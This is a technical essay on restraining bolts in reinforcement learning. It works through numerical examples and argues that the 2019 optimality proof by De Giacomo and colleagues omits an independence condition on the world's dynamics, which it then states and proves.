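All of this requires the product state to contain whatever the next reward depends on, which is easy to get wrong with more elaborate automata. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true-or-false formulas with formulas that can be satisfied to any degree from 0 to 1. Its monitor keeps running minima and maxima in registers and takes the reward from them. The paper states that a Markov policy on the product is enough, but the product it defines contains only the monitor's state and the world's state. Two histories can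 reach the same product state with different highest values so far, say 0.9 and 0.2, and the same step can then bring different rewards. The result therefore needs the registers to be part of the state.

### The corridor in numbers

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the pair it leads to, and the value of a pair is the value of its best action. This is the Bellman equation, simplified because no move in the corridor involves chance.

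We can compute the values backward from the goal. In cell 1 with q1, the agent has used the reader, and going right earns 1 from its own reward function and 1 from the bolt. No policy can collect more than 2, so V(q1, cell 1) = 2. In cell 0 with q1, going right leads to cell 1 with q1 one step later, so V(q1, cell 0) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. At the start, going left leads to the reader and is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, while going straight into the lab is worth 1. So V(q0, cell 1) = 1.62.

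| Pair | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| q0, cell 1 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 1 |
| q1, cell 0 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| q1, cell 1 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The detour by way of the reader takes two extra steps, so it is worth 2γ², against 1 for the direct route, and is better if γ is above about 0.71. With a lower γ, the best move in cell 1 is to go right in both automaton states, so the agent could ignore q.

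A deterministic policy that uses only the cell number can do no better than go straight to the lab, which is worth 1, compared with 1.62 for the policy that uses q.

Tossing a coin helps a little. Suppose the agent goes left in cell 1 with probability p, and always goes right in cell 0, where waiting would only cost time. Let x be its expected return in cell 1 after it has used the reader. With probability 1 − p it enters the lab and earns 2. With probability p it goes left, comes back two steps later, and is in the same position with everything discounted by 0.9² = 0.81. So

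x = 2(1 − p) + 0.81px, which gives x = 2(1 − p) / (1 − 0.81p).

At the start, the agent has not used the reader yet, so going right earns only 1. Its expected return is

(1 − p) + 0.81px = (1 − p)(1 + 0.81p) / (1 − 0.81p).

A fair coin, with p = 0.5, gives 0.5 × 1.405 / 0.595, or about 1.18. The best p, about 0.47, improves this only in the third decimal place. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports, citing earlier work, that randomised policies without memory can do significantly better than deterministic ones. In the corridor, randomising recovers less than a third of the gap between 1 and 1.62, because the coin sometimes sends the agent past the reader without stopping and sometimes sends it back there for no reason.

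### Learning on a product that nobody builds

The calculation above used the corridor's layout and the rule, and a reinforcement learner starts out with neither. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, do without them. Both keep an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in state x. After a step from x to x′ with reward r, Q-learning makes the update

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)],

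where b ranges over the actions available in x′ and α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

Neither update contains a transition probability or a reward function, but the algorithms assume that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on x and a. This assumption fails if x is the cell number alone, because going right from cell 1 sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 2, depending on where the agent has been. The equivalence result guarantees that the assumption holds if x is the pair (q, s).

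The learner therefore never needs a table of the product. The world produces s′, a monitor running the automata produces q′ and the reward, and the learner treats (q′, s′) as its next state. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the transformation "is never done explicitly"; the learner merely assumes that the underlying model has the form of the product. It needs estimates only for the pairs it visits.

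Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at 0 and the agent happens to go left, right, right in each of its first three episodes. Setting α = 1 is safe because nothing in the corridor is random. In the first episode only the last step brings a reward, so the estimate for going right in (q1, cell 1) becomes 2. In the second, the step out of cell 0 leads to (q1, cell 1), which now has a known value, so the estimate for that step becomes 1.8. In the third, the estimate for going left from the start becomes 1.62. These estimates match the hand calculation for the three moves, though the learner had no information about badges or labs. It still has to try the other moves to find out that these are the best.

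### Where full observation comes in

The product is Markov because the automata read the same state that the policy observes. The probability of moving from (q, s) to (q′, s′) under action a is Tr(s, a, s′) if the automata move from q to q′ on reading s′, and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. *LANTERN* (2026), a paper on transferring what an agent has learned to new tasks, shows the automaton's dependence on the state explicitly with a labelling function L, which computes the automaton's input L(s′) from s′. A footnote to the corresponding theorem in the 2019 paper on restraining bolts notes that the formulas may refer to all features of the world at this stage, because the agent's features and the bolt's are not yet separate.

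Separating them removes this property. The bolt's automaton then reads a fluent configuration ℓ′ from the bolt's own sensors, which s′ need not determine. The probability of a particular ℓ′ may depend on the current configuration ℓ, which the agent cannot observe and q may not reveal. The agent could therefore take the same action in the same pair (q, s) on two occasions and have different probabilities for the next q. The equivalence result still holds for the triple (q, s, ℓ), but the agent cannot base its actions on the triple, so the 2019 proof needs a further argument to carry the result over to the pair.

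## The optimality theorem and its proof, step by step

De Giacomo and colleagues' 2019 paper uses Lemmas 4 and 5 and Theorem 6 to get from the triple (q, s, ℓ) to the pair (q, s). Lemma 4 is correct, but Lemma 5 and the proof of Theorem 6 each contain a step that the published argument does not fully justify.

### The formal problem

An instance of the problem is a pair Mrb = ⟨Mag, RB⟩. Mag = ⟨S, A, Tr, R⟩ is the agent's own MDP, and RB is the bolt. A solution is a policy

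π : (Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S)* → A

with the highest expected discounted sum of the agent's own rewards and the bolt's, starting from the initial agent state. The star stands for finite sequences, so π maps the whole list of product states so far to the next action.

An expected sum requires probabilities, and Mag has probabilities for agent states only. Nothing in it gives the chance that the next guest is a minor. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's actions induce a joint transition function

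T : S × L × A → Prob(S × L),

which gives, for the present agent state, fluent configuration and action, the probability of every next combination of agent state and fluent configuration. When the robot holds out wine to a child, T might give probability 0.95 to a next moment in which the gripper is empty and *minor* and *wine* are both true, and 0.05 to one in which the robot still holds the glass. The agent has no access to T, and neither does the bolt.

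In a footnote, the four researchers call this assumption "quite loose", because L can be enlarged at will to obtain T. Suppose the guests swap seats whenever the music stops, and neither the robot nor the bolt has a microphone. The current s and ℓ then don't determine the probability that a child will be sitting at table 4 a moment later, since that also depends on the music. Adding a fluent *music* to L solves this. The bolt doesn't need a sensor for it, because only fluents that occur in the formulas affect the automata.

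In the extreme case, L can describe everything about the world that the agent's features leave out. T is then the world's own dynamics, and the assumption amounts to little more than that the world is Markov and has finitely many states. So the footnote is right. But the agent observes nothing in L, and the last step of the proof must show that nothing in L, including every fluent added to obtain T, affects the agent's expected return once q and s are fixed.

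From here the argument passes through three further decision processes:

| Process | Its states | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Mrb, the original problem | s, with the bolt attached | all pairs (q, s) so far |
| Mn, after Lemma 4 | (s, ℓ) | all pairs (q, s) so far |
| M′, after Lemma 5 | (q, s, ℓ) | the present pair (q, s) |
| Mq, after Theorem 6 | (q, s) | the present pair (q, s) |

### Lemma 4: one process for both observers

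Lemma 4 combines the agent and the bolt in a single non-Markovian reward decision process, Mn. Its states are the pairs (s, ℓ), its dynamics are T, and its rewards come from formulas. The bolt's rewards already have that form. The agent's own reward does not, so De Giacomo and colleagues translate it, adding for each possible step from s to s′ by action a the formula

◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○(Last ∧ s′))

with reward R(s, a, s′). Since the process evaluates each formula on the trace so far, this one is true exactly when the latest step went from s to s′ by a. Without *Last*, the agent would go on collecting the reward for a step it took long ago.

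The corridor has three cells and two moves, so this gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 formulas, and only the one for entering the lab from cell 1 has a nonzero reward. The number of formulas grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent with ten true-or-false features has 1,024 states and about a million combinations of s and s′ for each action. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge this growth, but they remove the formulas in the next step, so it does not affect the learner.

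An ordinary policy for Mn could base its actions on the fluents, so the lemma has to admit only policies that use the fluents just to run the automata. Two histories that produce the same sequence of pairs (q, s) must lead to the same action. If the robot reaches Anna's table by the same route on two evenings, with the rule unbroken both times, the policy must choose the same action, even if Anna is 12 on one evening and 30 on the other.

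With this restriction, Lemma 4 is little more than a change of notation, because Mn has the same policies, probabilities and rewards as the original problem. Favorito's thesis gives the proof as "By construction", which is enough for this lemma.

### Lemma 5: from the whole history to the present pair

The next step applies the product construction to Mn, which gives an MDP, M′, with states (q, s, ℓ). The construction is the same as in the fully observed case, except that it uses T as the dynamics and the automata read ℓ′ instead of s′. The reward R′ is again R(s, a, s′) plus the sum of rᵢ over the automata now in an accepting state.

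The agent's own reward depends only on the latest step, so the reward function of M′ can include it directly, and the 18 corridor formulas are no longer needed. The corridor now has 36 triples, combining three automaton states, three cells and four joint values of *badge* and *lab*, but the agent can reach only five of them.

All of this follows from the result for fully observed rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues then add that the learner need only consider policies of the form Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S → A, which assign one fixed action to each pair. They write that this restriction is "without loss of generality" compared with policies that use the whole sequence of pairs.

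The standard theorem about MDPs does not imply this, because it guarantees an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state, and the states of M′ are triples, so that policy may depend on all three components. An agent that observes only q and s faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent's observations do not determine the state. Earlier observations can then carry information about the hidden part of the present state, and a policy that ignores them can do worse than one that uses them.

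*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), a survey of ways to act on a summary of the past, gives an example that shows how much worse. An agent starts in cell 1 of an endless row and observes only its cell's colour, which is one of two. In each cell, one of two actions is right. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell onwards, and the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to cell 1. Action 0 is right in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is right everywhere else.

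A policy that counts its steps can choose the right action every time, for a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy with one fixed action per colour repeats a cycle of two right moves and one mistake, for a value of (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), or about 4. Sinha and Mahajan also let the policy randomize its actions, which made practically no difference in their simulations.

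They also give conditions under which forgetting is harmless. Let z be any summary of the history that the agent can update from its latest observation and action. For an agent with a bolt, z is the pair (q, s). The conditions are:

- (P1) given the whole history and the next action, the expected reward depends only on z and the action;
- (P2) given the whole history and the next action, the probabilities for the next z depend only on z and the action.

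If P1 and P2 both hold, some policy with one fixed action for each z is optimal among all policies that may use the full history. For the bolt, P2 implies P1, because q, s, a, q′ and s′ together determine the reward. Lemma 5 would therefore follow if the agent's earlier observations never helped to predict the next pair (q′, s′).

Earlier steps sometimes do help predict the next one. Suppose one guest comes to the party each evening, a child half of the time, and the rule is that no minor may get wine. The robot is at the table with a glass of wine and has not yet broken the rule. On its first visit, handing over the glass breaks the rule with probability ½. If the robot has already given this guest wine and q did not change, the guest must be an adult, and the probability is 0. The pair (q, s) and the action are the same on both visits but the probabilities differ, so P2 fails.

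Since P1 and P2 are sufficient conditions, a problem that violates them may still have an optimal policy without memory. Showing this would need a separate argument for each problem, and the 2019 paper has no general one. Favorito again justifies his version of Lemma 5 with "By construction", but the construction makes the triple Markov, not the pair.

### Theorem 6: dropping the fluents

The learner cannot use M′ directly because it cannot tell the states of M′ apart. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan wrote in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that all the theory of reinforcement learning and much of its practice dealt with Markov problems, while in many real tasks the learner knows the state only incompletely. To use that theory, De Giacomo and colleagues define an ordinary MDP, Mq, on what the agent does observe. It has states (q, s), the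 same actions, and a reward function R″ that uses the same sum as R′. Its transition function, Tr″, is the "marginalization" of the one for M′ with respect to L. The two parts of Theorem 6 are that learning with the bolt reduces to learning on Mq, and that the agent can learn an optimal policy for the original problem by learning one for Mq.

Marginalising over a variable means adding up the probabilities of all the cases that differ only in that variable. This is straightforward for the next configuration ℓ′. For example, the probability that the robot ends up at table 4 with the rule intact is the probability that it does so with a child at the table plus the probability that it does so with an adult there.

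The present configuration ℓ is harder to remove, because the transition probability is conditioned on it. Summing over ℓ′ still leaves a separate probability of reaching (q′, s′) for each ℓ. To get a single number, we must average these probabilities, weighted by how likely each ℓ is given q and s. In the single-guest example, the weights are half and half on the first visit and all on "adult" after a successful glass of wine. They depend on what the agent did before, so no single function Tr″ of q, s and a describes both visits. Mq is well defined as it stands only if the average is the same for all weights, which means that ℓ does not affect the probability of the next pair.

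### The proof, line by line

The proof of Theorem 6 is meant to show that ℓ indeed makes no difference. De Giacomo and colleagues begin by using Lemma 5 to confine attention to policies π of the form Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S → A in M′. They then note that the rewards agree:

R′(q, s, ℓ, a, q′, s′, ℓ′) = R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) for all ℓ and ℓ′.

This is correct because the fluents affect the bolt's reward only through q′, and the agent's own reward depends on s, a and s′.

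The proof's central claim, which the four researchers call its "crux", is that under an optimal policy the value of a state of M′ does not depend on the fluents:

V(q, s, ℓ₁) = V(q, s, ℓ₂) for all ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.

To establish it, they write out the Bellman equation for the policy. With a = π(q, s),

V(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [r + γV(q′, s′, ℓ′)],

where r is the reward that R′ gives for the step and the sum runs over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. For the first move in the corridor the sum has only one term with a probability above 0, and it gives the familiar value of 1.62.

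Because the rewards agree, R″ can take the place of R′:

V(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γV(q′, s′, ℓ′)].

On the right-hand side, the present configuration ℓ now occurs only in the condition of the probability. The next move is to remove it from there. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that one can compute q′ from q and ℓ′, so that "we do not need ℓ", and conclude:

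P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

If this equation holds, the rest is simple. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation no longer contains ℓ at all, so it gives the same number for every ℓ, and V depends only on q and s. The same is then true of V(q′, s′, ℓ′) inside the sum, which becomes V(q′, s′). The bracket no longer varies with ℓ′, so it can move outside the sum over ℓ′:

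V(q, s) = Σ [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γV(q′, s′)] Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a),

where the outer sum runs over q′ and s′ and the inner one over ℓ′. Adding up the inner sum gives

V(q, s) = Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γV(q′, s′)].

This is the Bellman equation of the same policy in Mq. The published proof ends there, but the remaining steps are routine. With a discount factor below 1, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has exactly one solution, so the policy has the same value in Mq as in M′. Since this applies to every policy with one action per pair, the best such policy in Mq is also the best in M′. Lemma 5 is supposed to ensure that no policy with memory beats it.

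### What the automaton argument proves

The premise of the replacement step is true. An automaton's next state depends on its present state and the configuration it reads, and the configuration it reads is ℓ′. The question is what follows from this about the joint probability, and one can find out by splitting the probability into factors:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′ | q, ℓ′) × P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a).

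The factor P(q′ | q, ℓ′) is 1 if the automata move from q to q′ on reading ℓ′, and 0 otherwise. By the premise, q′ does not depend on ℓ once q and ℓ′ are known, so this factor omits ℓ. The other factor is the joint transition function T, which the premise does not affect. T takes ℓ as an input because the present configuration usually affects the next one. For example, a guest who is a minor now will still be one after the robot has handed over a glass.

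So the replacement step removes ℓ only from the factor that never contained it, and the other factor still depends on ℓ. The glass of wine leads to a broken rule when a child is at the table but not when an adult is, though in each case the bolt computes q′ from q and ℓ′ alone. No single value of P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a) can equal the probability in both cases.

The step needs a further premise about the world. The equation as written holds only if, for a given q, s and a, the present fluents do not help to predict either the next agent state or the next fluents. The weaker independence condition, that they do not help to predict the next q and the next s, would be enough for the theorem itself. The equation holds in the corridor because the cell number already determines both fluents. But De Giacomo and colleagues state the theorem for any agent and any bolt, and expressly say that the relationship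 between the sequences of fluent configurations and agent states is unknown.

The proof also seems to be missing something because it never uses optimality, although its conclusion is about optimal policies. The Bellman equation it starts from holds for every policy with one action per pair. If the argument worked, a robot that always serves wine would have the same expected return from a child as from an adult, even when the host's reward depends on keeping wine from children.

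The notation makes the gap easy to overlook. The proof begins by abbreviating the transition function of M′ as P(s′ | s, a), which omits ℓ. The definition of M′ also uses the symbol for the agent's own transition function where it must mean the joint one. Neither slip affects the later equations, which show all the variables, but both make it look as if the fluents have already been eliminated.

The two doubtful steps are closely related. Suppose the replacement equation holds in some world for every action. One can compute the optimal values of M′ by setting every value to 0 and then repeatedly giving each state the value of its best action, calculated from the latest values. The rewards and probabilities do not depend on ℓ, so neither do the values after the first round or any later one. The best action is therefore the same for all ℓ, and M′ has an optimal policy with one action per pair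 (q, s). A policy that also used the fluents and the full history would do no better. "Without loss of generality" in Lemma 5 would then be justified. But the paper states the lemma first and uses it to prove the theorem, so neither step supports the other.

### The 2018 wording and the 2022 proof

If the replacement step were valid in general, hiding the fluents would never make the agent worse off, provided that it receives q. But in the July 2018 version, where a solution was a policy of the form S* → A, the researchers conceded that ignoring the fluents may mean discarding better policies.

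The 2019 paper does not include this concession, though it would still have been accurate. The paper's policies also receive the automaton states, but the example of the robot whose guests change seats every evening shows that this recovers only part of the loss.

Not mentioning this loss is not an error in itself. Under the 2019 definition, a solution is the best policy among those that use only q and s, and both lemmas state this restriction openly. But a reader who finds no mention of the loss, and then reads a proof that values do not depend on the fluents, could reasonably conclude that there is no loss.

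Three years later, Favorito repeated the proof in his thesis, including the sentence about computing q′ and the conclusion drawn from it. In a later chapter, on agents that learn by imitating an expert with different sensors, he takes it as proven in 2019 that the bolt can guide an agent across different representations, and he builds on that result.

Favorito also argues that the set-up is not a POMDP, because in a POMDP the agent cannot directly access the features needed to evaluate the formulas and can only estimate them from its observations, whereas with a bolt they remain visible and the learning agent doesn't use them. However, they are visible to the bolt, and the policy receives q and s and has the same expected return whether the fluents are inaccessible to the agent or merely unused. For the purposes of the theorem, the agent faces a POMDP with hidden state (q, s, ℓ) and observation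 (q, s). He closes the chapter by proposing future work on the theoretical properties that make the separation between the two sets of features effective.

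## What the theorem needs from the world's dynamics

The premise missing from the proof of Theorem 6 concerns the world, so no property of automata can supply it. De Giacomo and colleagues make three assumptions about how the world behaves:

- The agent state and the fluents are jointly Markov, with the transition function T.
- The agent state is Markov by itself. Adding up T over all next fluent configurations gives Tr, the transition function of the agent's own MDP.
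- The world updates every automaton correctly, so the agent always receives the true q.

The assumption about the agent state means that the fluents cannot influence the next s. Tr takes only s and a as inputs, so the sum over ℓ′ has to be the same for every current ℓ. For example, when the robot drives towards table 4, its chance of arriving can't depend on whether a child is sitting there. None of the three assumptions limits how the fluents influence the next q.

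### The independence condition and the corrected theorem

Call a configuration ℓ possible at (q, s) if the agent can ever be in agent state s, with automaton state q, while the fluents have the values ℓ. The independence condition requires that for every pair (q, s), every action a and any two possible configurations ℓ₁ and ℓ₂,

P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ₁, a) = P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ₂, a) for all q′ and s′.

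P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) is the sum of the probabilities that T assigns to s′ together with each ℓ′ that takes the automata from q to q′. The present fluents ℓ may still help to predict the next fluents ℓ′, as long as they don't change this sum.

If the condition holds, the theorem is true in a slightly stronger form than the 2019 one. Mq is then an ordinary MDP with a single transition function, and an optimal policy for it, with one action per pair (q, s), is optimal in the world, even compared with policies that see every fluent and remember everything.

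The proof computes the optimal values of M′ in rounds. Set V₀ to 0 everywhere, and let

Vₙ₊₁(q, s, ℓ) = maxₐ Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γVₙ(q′, s′, ℓ′)],

where the sum runs over all q′, s′ and ℓ′. V₀ does not depend on the fluents. Suppose Vₙ doesn't either. Then the bracket is the same for every ℓ′, so we can add up the probabilities over ℓ′ first:

Vₙ₊₁(q, s, ℓ) = maxₐ Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γVₙ(q′, s′)].

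The independence condition makes the probabilities on the right the same for every ℓ, so Vₙ₊₁ does not depend on the fluents. By induction, this holds in every round. Since γ is below 1, the rounds converge to the optimal values of M′, which therefore depend only on q and s. The best action is also the same for every ℓ, both in each round and in the limit. The limiting best actions form a policy on pairs (q, s) that is optimal in M′, even among policies that use the fluents. Each round is also a round of the same calculation for Mq, so Mq has the same optimal values and best actions.

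The condition does not appear in the 2019 paper or in Favorito's thesis. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the preprint that preceded the conference paper, contains the same proof in its final version, also without the condition.

### Lumpability and bisimulation

The general question of when a Markov process stays Markov after we discard part of its state is much older than the bolt. For processes without actions, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell answered it in 1960 with a condition they called lumpability. Suppose the states are grouped into blocks. If all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks, the sequence of blocks is itself a Markov process.

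Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, use the corresponding idea for MDPs, a homogeneous partition. States in the same block must have the same rewards and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each block. The blocks then become the states of a smaller MDP, and solving it solves the original. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) developed this into a relation between states that they called stochastic bisimulation. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a paper on learning at several levels of detail, points out that stochastic bisimulation has the same expressive power as an MDP homomorphism, a map from one MDP to another that preserves transition probabilities and rewards.

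For the bolt, each block consists of all the triples (q, s, ℓ) with the same q and s. Triples in the same block have the same rewards because R′ does not depend on the fluents. The independence condition therefore amounts to requiring that this partition be homogeneous or, equivalently, that dropping ℓ be a homomorphism from M′ to Mq.

One could also compare triples by what the agent would observe from them over time. Castro and Panangaden, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call two states trace equivalent if every sequence of actions produces the same probabilities of observation sequences from both. They find that the relationship between trace equivalence and bisimulation changes with the amount and kind of partial observability. For the bolt, whose agent observes q and s, requiring trace equivalence of all triples that share a pair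 is the same as requiring bisimulation. If two triples produce the same sequences of pairs with the same probabilities, they give the next pair the same probabilities, which is the independence condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, triples that share a pair give the next pair the same probabilities, then the one after that, and so on.

Dean and Givan's algorithm splits the blocks of a partition until it is homogeneous. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states that the result is the unique smallest homogeneous partition, whatever the order of the splits. Someone who knew T could run the algorithm from the blocks (q, s) to find what else the agent needs to be told. Neither the agent nor the bolt has T, but we can run it by hand for a small example.

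### Worlds that satisfy the condition

The simplest case is a world in which s determines the fluents, as in the corridor with the badge reader. Only one configuration is then possible at each pair, so the condition holds trivially.

The automaton state can also determine the fluents. With the formula ◇(Last ∧ minor), for example, it determines *minor*. It is enough for q and s to determine ℓ together, with s determining some fluents and q the others.

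The condition can hold even if the agent can't work out the current fluents. Suppose the last move determines them, so that ℓ′ is a function of s, a and s′. For example, a fluent might be true whenever the robot has just beeped. The robot's position doesn't show whether it has just beeped, and q may not show it either. But when the robot acts again, s and a determine the probability of each s′, and q, s, a and s′ determine q′, so the current ℓ isn't needed.

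ℓ′ may also be random, provided that its probabilities depend only on s, a and s′. Suppose the robot leaves a glass of wine on an unattended bar and a passer-by, who is a child half of the time, takes it. The bolt records whether a minor got wine. The robot never learns who took the glass, but seeing the fluents would not have helped, because nobody could have known beforehand who would take it.

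The condition fails when a fluent persists, affects a later q and is not reflected in the current pair. An example is whether the party's only guest is a child or an adult, which stays the same all evening.

### A world in which the theorem fails

The theorem is false in the following world, which satisfies all three stated assumptions. The agent observes one of five states. Each episode starts in s₀, and the world moves to A or B with probability ½ each. Both lead to C, and C leads to E, where the episode ends. The agent has two actions, left and right, which don't affect where it goes, and it has no rewards of its own.

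```
        1/2
      +-----> A ---+
      |            |
s0 ---+            +---> C ---> E
      |            |
      +-----> B ---+
        1/2
```

The bolt observes two fluents, h and g. The fluent h is true if and only if the world has passed through A. At C, "left" makes g true if h is true, and "right" makes g true if h is false. The bolt has one formula, ◇g, with reward 1, so the action that earns the reward at C depends on whether the world has passed through A.

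The joint process is Markov because s, h, g and the action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next. The agent state is Markov by itself because the moves between the five states do not depend on h, g or the past. The bolt updates its two-state automaton correctly.

An agent that remembers whether it passed through A or B can always make g true. The reward comes with the third move, so this policy is worth 0.9² = 0.81 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that uses only (q, s) can't do this, because on both routes the agent reaches C with the automaton still in its initial state. Either action then makes g true half of the time, as does choosing at random, so every policy on (q, s) is worth 0.405.

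Under the 2019 definition, a solution may use the whole sequence of pairs, which includes A or B, so the solution is worth 0.81. According to Theorem 6, the agent can learn it by solving Mq, but the best policy in Mq is worth half as much. The agent saw A or B with its own sensors, so it had the information it needed, but a learner that works on (q, s) discards the observation one step later.

The claim presented as the crux of the proof also fails here. If the policy goes left at C, the value at C is 1 when h is true and 0 when it is false, even though q and s are the same. Dean and Givan's procedure, started from the pairs, uses the value of h to split only one block, the one for C before g has come true. Adding one bit, the value of h in that block, would therefore be enough for the theorem to hold.

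### When the transition function depends on the policy

Mq at least exists in this world, because half of all visits to C come through A, whatever the agent does. Averaging over h therefore always gives "left" a probability of ½ of making g true.

The next example changes only the beginning. In s₀ the agent chooses between "up", which leads to A with probability 0.9, and "down", which leads to A with probability 0.1. The three assumptions still hold, but the probability that "left" at C makes g true is now 0.9 for an agent that goes up, 0.1 for one that goes down, and something in between for one that mixes the two. The marginalised transition function of Theorem 6 requires a single value for this probability, so it is not well defined here.

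| What the agent acts on | Value with a fair start | Value when the agent chooses up or down |
|---|---|---|
| (q, s) | 0.405 | 0.729 at best, 0.081 at worst |
| (q, s) and its own memory of A or B | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the changed world, the best policies on (q, s) go up and then left, or down and then right. Each is correct nine times out of ten, while the other two combinations are correct only one time in ten.

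The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty for an agent that estimates transition probabilities between its observations and then solves for the best policy. If the world isn't Markov in those observations, the probabilities change when the agent adopts the new policy, so that policy may not be the best one.

### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning never estimates transition probabilities, but the problem reappears in the values it learns. Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that Q-learning converges even when observations hide part of the state, provided the agent learns while following one fixed policy that tries every action. The limit solves a Bellman equation that averages over the hidden states, weighted by their long-run frequencies under that policy. In an MDP the limit does not depend on how the agent explores, but Singh and colleagues note that no algorithm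 can keep this independence when part of the state is hidden.

Suppose that in the changed world the agent goes up in three quarters of its training episodes. Then h is true on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 of its visits to C. The estimate for going left at C is an average of the rewards that followed, so it approaches 0.7, and the estimate for going right approaches 0.3. A and B both lead to C without reward, so their values both approach 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Going up and going down lead to A and B in different proportions, but since A and B have the same value, both estimates at the start approach 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.567.

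In the finished table, left has the higher value at C, and up and down are tied. If sampling noise leads the agent to choose up, it has one of the best policies on (q, s), worth 0.729. If noise leads it to choose down, its policy is worth only 0.081. The table's estimate is 0.567 in either case. If the agent had gone up in exactly half of its episodes, the two actions at C would also tie, and the agent could end up with any of the four combinations of actions.

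The problem is that the update looks only one step ahead. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with six states, in which two observations lead to the same third observation without any reward, but only one of them reliably leads to a reward of 2 afterwards. The simplest one-step method for evaluating a policy gives both the same value. A learner that credits each move with the reward of the whole episode avoids this problem. In the changed world, it would learn that going up gives more reward, provided that it usually goes left at C.

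Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, remark that the 1994 proof left open what the limit means. They generalise the convergence result to any process, Markov or not, in which the learner sees a finite number of states and actions. The learner must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step size must shrink in proportion to the number of visits. The average reward after each pair and the frequencies of the states that follow it must also converge. The estimates then converge, from any starting values, to the solution of an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are those limits. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) gives a similar limit for a learner that follows a fixed randomised policy.

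For a bolt that violates the independence condition, the theorem of Kara and Yüksel therefore gives Mq a definite meaning, but that meaning depends on how the agent explores. Without further conditions, the theorem does not guarantee that the solution of Mq performs well in the real world.

Learners usually change their policy as they learn, mostly taking the action that looks best, so the averages may not settle. According to the survey, Q-learning copes well with small departures from the Markov property but oscillates in some simple environments. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2002 result by Perkins and Pendrith on a related learning method. The method has a point where it can settle if the agent's behaviour changes continuously with its estimates, but it may have none if the agent switches abruptly to whichever action looks best,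 apart from occasional random actions. In their experiments, the agent that failed to converge performed better than the one that converged.

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) studies learners that compute their estimates as weighted sums of features instead of storing them in a table. Q-learning may then fail to converge, because the policy it explores with visits states at different frequencies than the policy it is learning about. It converges under a condition that keeps the two policies close together.

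How much does a small violation cost? *Model Reduction Techniques* also considers partitions in which the states of a block agree only to within some ε, and a standard argument gives a bound for the bolt. Suppose that changing ℓ never changes the probability of any set of next pairs by more than ε, and that the reward at each step lies between 0 and R. Future returns then lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so averaging over the fluents misjudges any one step by at most εR/(1 − γ). These errors add up over time to at most εR/(1 − γ)². They can make the best policy look worse than it is and another policy look better, so the policy learned from the averaged process loses at most

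2εR / (1 − γ)²

compared with a policy that sees every fluent. With γ = 0.9 this is 200εR, and no return can exceed 10R, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.05. With γ = 0.999, the value used in the 2019 runs, it is informative only below 0.0005.

The bound also grows in proportion to R, which fits the warning by Singh and colleagues that performance need not degrade gracefully. In their simplest example, two states look alike to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it in place. The rewarding action is different in the two states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart gets a return of 10, while one that always takes the same action gets at best 1 − 9 = −8. The gap grows without limit as R increases.

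### Repairing the bolt

In the five-state world, the bolt's owner can restore the lost value by adding a zero-reward formula, just as the party's host could add one for guests' ages. The pair is (◇h, 0), and its automaton has one state for "h has not been true yet" and one for "h has been true". The agent receives the automaton's current state as part of q, learns to go left at C after h and right otherwise, and earns 0.81. The same addition works when the agent chooses between up and down. At C, q now determines h, so the independence condition holds.

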